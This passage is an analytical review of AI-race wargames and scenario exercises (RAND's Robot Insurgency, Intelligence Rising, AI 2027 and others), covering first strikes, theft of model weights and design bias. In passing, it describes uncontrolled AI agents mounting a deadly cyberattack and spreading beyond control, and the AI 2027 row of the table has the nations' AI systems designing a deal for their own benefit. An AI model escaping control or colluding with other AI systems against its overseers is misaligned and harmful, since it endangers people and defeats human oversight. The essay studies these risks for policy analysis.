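RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the cyberattack exercise mentioned earlier, shows how a government could attack the wrong country. The cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that if China were responsible, players would have considered the attack an act of war and wanted forceful moves to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.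 Stopping the agents would require China's help to lock down networks, which would be very hard to get after a week of preparing to fight China.

Players became more willing to take drastic action when they thought more attacks might be coming. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military communications. These steps would give the United States time to investigate without committing it to action against anyone.

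### Intelligence Rising

Players in the game Intelligence Rising compete with one another, whereas RAND's players advise one government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams can keep either choice secret, and they commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

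In wargames, teams usually steal from rivals before they fight them. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events, and late in the game it often surprised teams that had neglected security. One bloc frequently led in hacking while the other led in AI research, so a single successful theft could change which bloc was ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up armed forces could be less destabilising than building up hacking power, perhaps because rivals can see a military buildup.

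In "quite a few games", the bloc that was losing attacked the leader just before the leader could build what the designers call radically transformative AI, roughly equivalent to AGI. Some of these attacks were cyberattacks and others were military, and in a few games a team used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers, killed researchers, interrupted safety work and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

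Taiwan came up often. In about a third of the most recent games, China's main reason for acting against Taiwan was to get chips, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's plants. The seizures set American companies back but didn't stop them, and China sometimes gained by restarting production. In reality, restarting production would be harder without foreign parts and engineers.

Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke them. A major reason was the losing side's fear of permanent domination. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often depended on the sides first promising that the winner would leave the loser's political system alone. They also saw games go better when players paused before reaching AGI. But no team that built the most advanced AI ever delayed using it for safety reasons, although the facilitator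 nearly always offered that option.

### Who attacks first

| Exercise | First hostile act | What ends the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (race continues) | China steals a model, and American sabotage follows | A deal that the two countries' AI systems design for their own benefit |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually spying or theft, with the losing bloc sometimes attacking near the end | Often a dice roll on whether the new AI is safe |
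| Two Moonshots | None, though players discuss ways to counter China's program | The exercise stops after the second round of advice |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | The exercise stops with the agents still spreading |

Hacking comes before missiles in both *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising. This order is plausible, since states already hack each other, but the agreement isn't strong evidence for it. Intelligence Rising lets teams hack in secret, and the two works come from overlapping circles of people who worry about advanced AI.

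Intelligence Rising seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The game's rules may explain the disagreement. Play usually ends soon after someone builds transformative AI, and several teams often do so on the same final turn, so players seldom have a monopoly to protect. A game that began with one country holding AGI would test their judgement better.

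Players could also be more willing to attack near the end of a game because they won't face retaliation that would come after it ends, while a real government can't count on escaping it. In the earlier example, the follower lost 15 points by striking, partly from retaliation, and struck only if it saw more than a 30% chance that the leader would disable it. If retaliation made up 10 of those points and the game ended before it arrived, the threshold would fall to 10%.

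Root's game-theory models are similarly limited. They show what follows from assumed payoffs, but not whether governments would see those payoffs the same way.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a crisis game between nuclear powers with 580 players. The game varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. But teams with the secret weapon tended to become overconfident and plan more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. By analogy, a country that leads in AI and has a new hacking ability might be more dangerous than a frightened country that is behind. The analogy is imperfect because the game was about nuclear forces, and no team expected to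 lose its independence to a superintelligence.

### Who plays and who writes the rules

No Chinese decision-makers took part in any of these exercises. RAND's players take the American side, so China can't explain itself, make an offer or depart from the script. In Intelligence Rising, most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese teams than Western ones. They tended to portray China as predictable and careful about AI safety, which may reflect their own assumptions more than how Beijing would act.

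CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise about a Taiwan crisis in 2027. Members of the US Congress played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent may be more realistic than an American guessing at Chinese policy. But past hacking operations are a poor guide to what China's leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose everything, because they have never faced that choice.

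The players also differ from the people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former senior officials. Five of the Intelligence Rising games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on AI risk.

Experienced officials may be more cautious. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), examined records of Cold War wargames and found that American officials and military officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. The occasional nuclear attacks in Intelligence Rising may therefore exaggerate the danger. But those officials had spent years thinking about nuclear war, and few leaders have thought about AGI for that long.

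Designers can steer the result of a scenario or wargame without meaning to. The three people who reviewed the Intelligence Rising games had also designed them, run them and judged what happened, and they acknowledge the problem. They built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. After a treaty, the facilitator might privately ask each team whether it wanted to cheat, which could give players the idea. RAND deliberately wrote Robot Insurgency around a loss of control over AI. *AI 2027* ends with the same outcome, which its writers were already worried about when they wrote it.

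The most important premise is that AGI will be sudden and decisive. *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising largely assume this. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to overcome a well-prepared nuclear deterrent, they make attacking look more tempting than it would be. Two Moonshots is more useful here because it lets players disagree about this premise, and their advice changed with their beliefs about it. RAND could measure that effect by telling half of its groups that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year.
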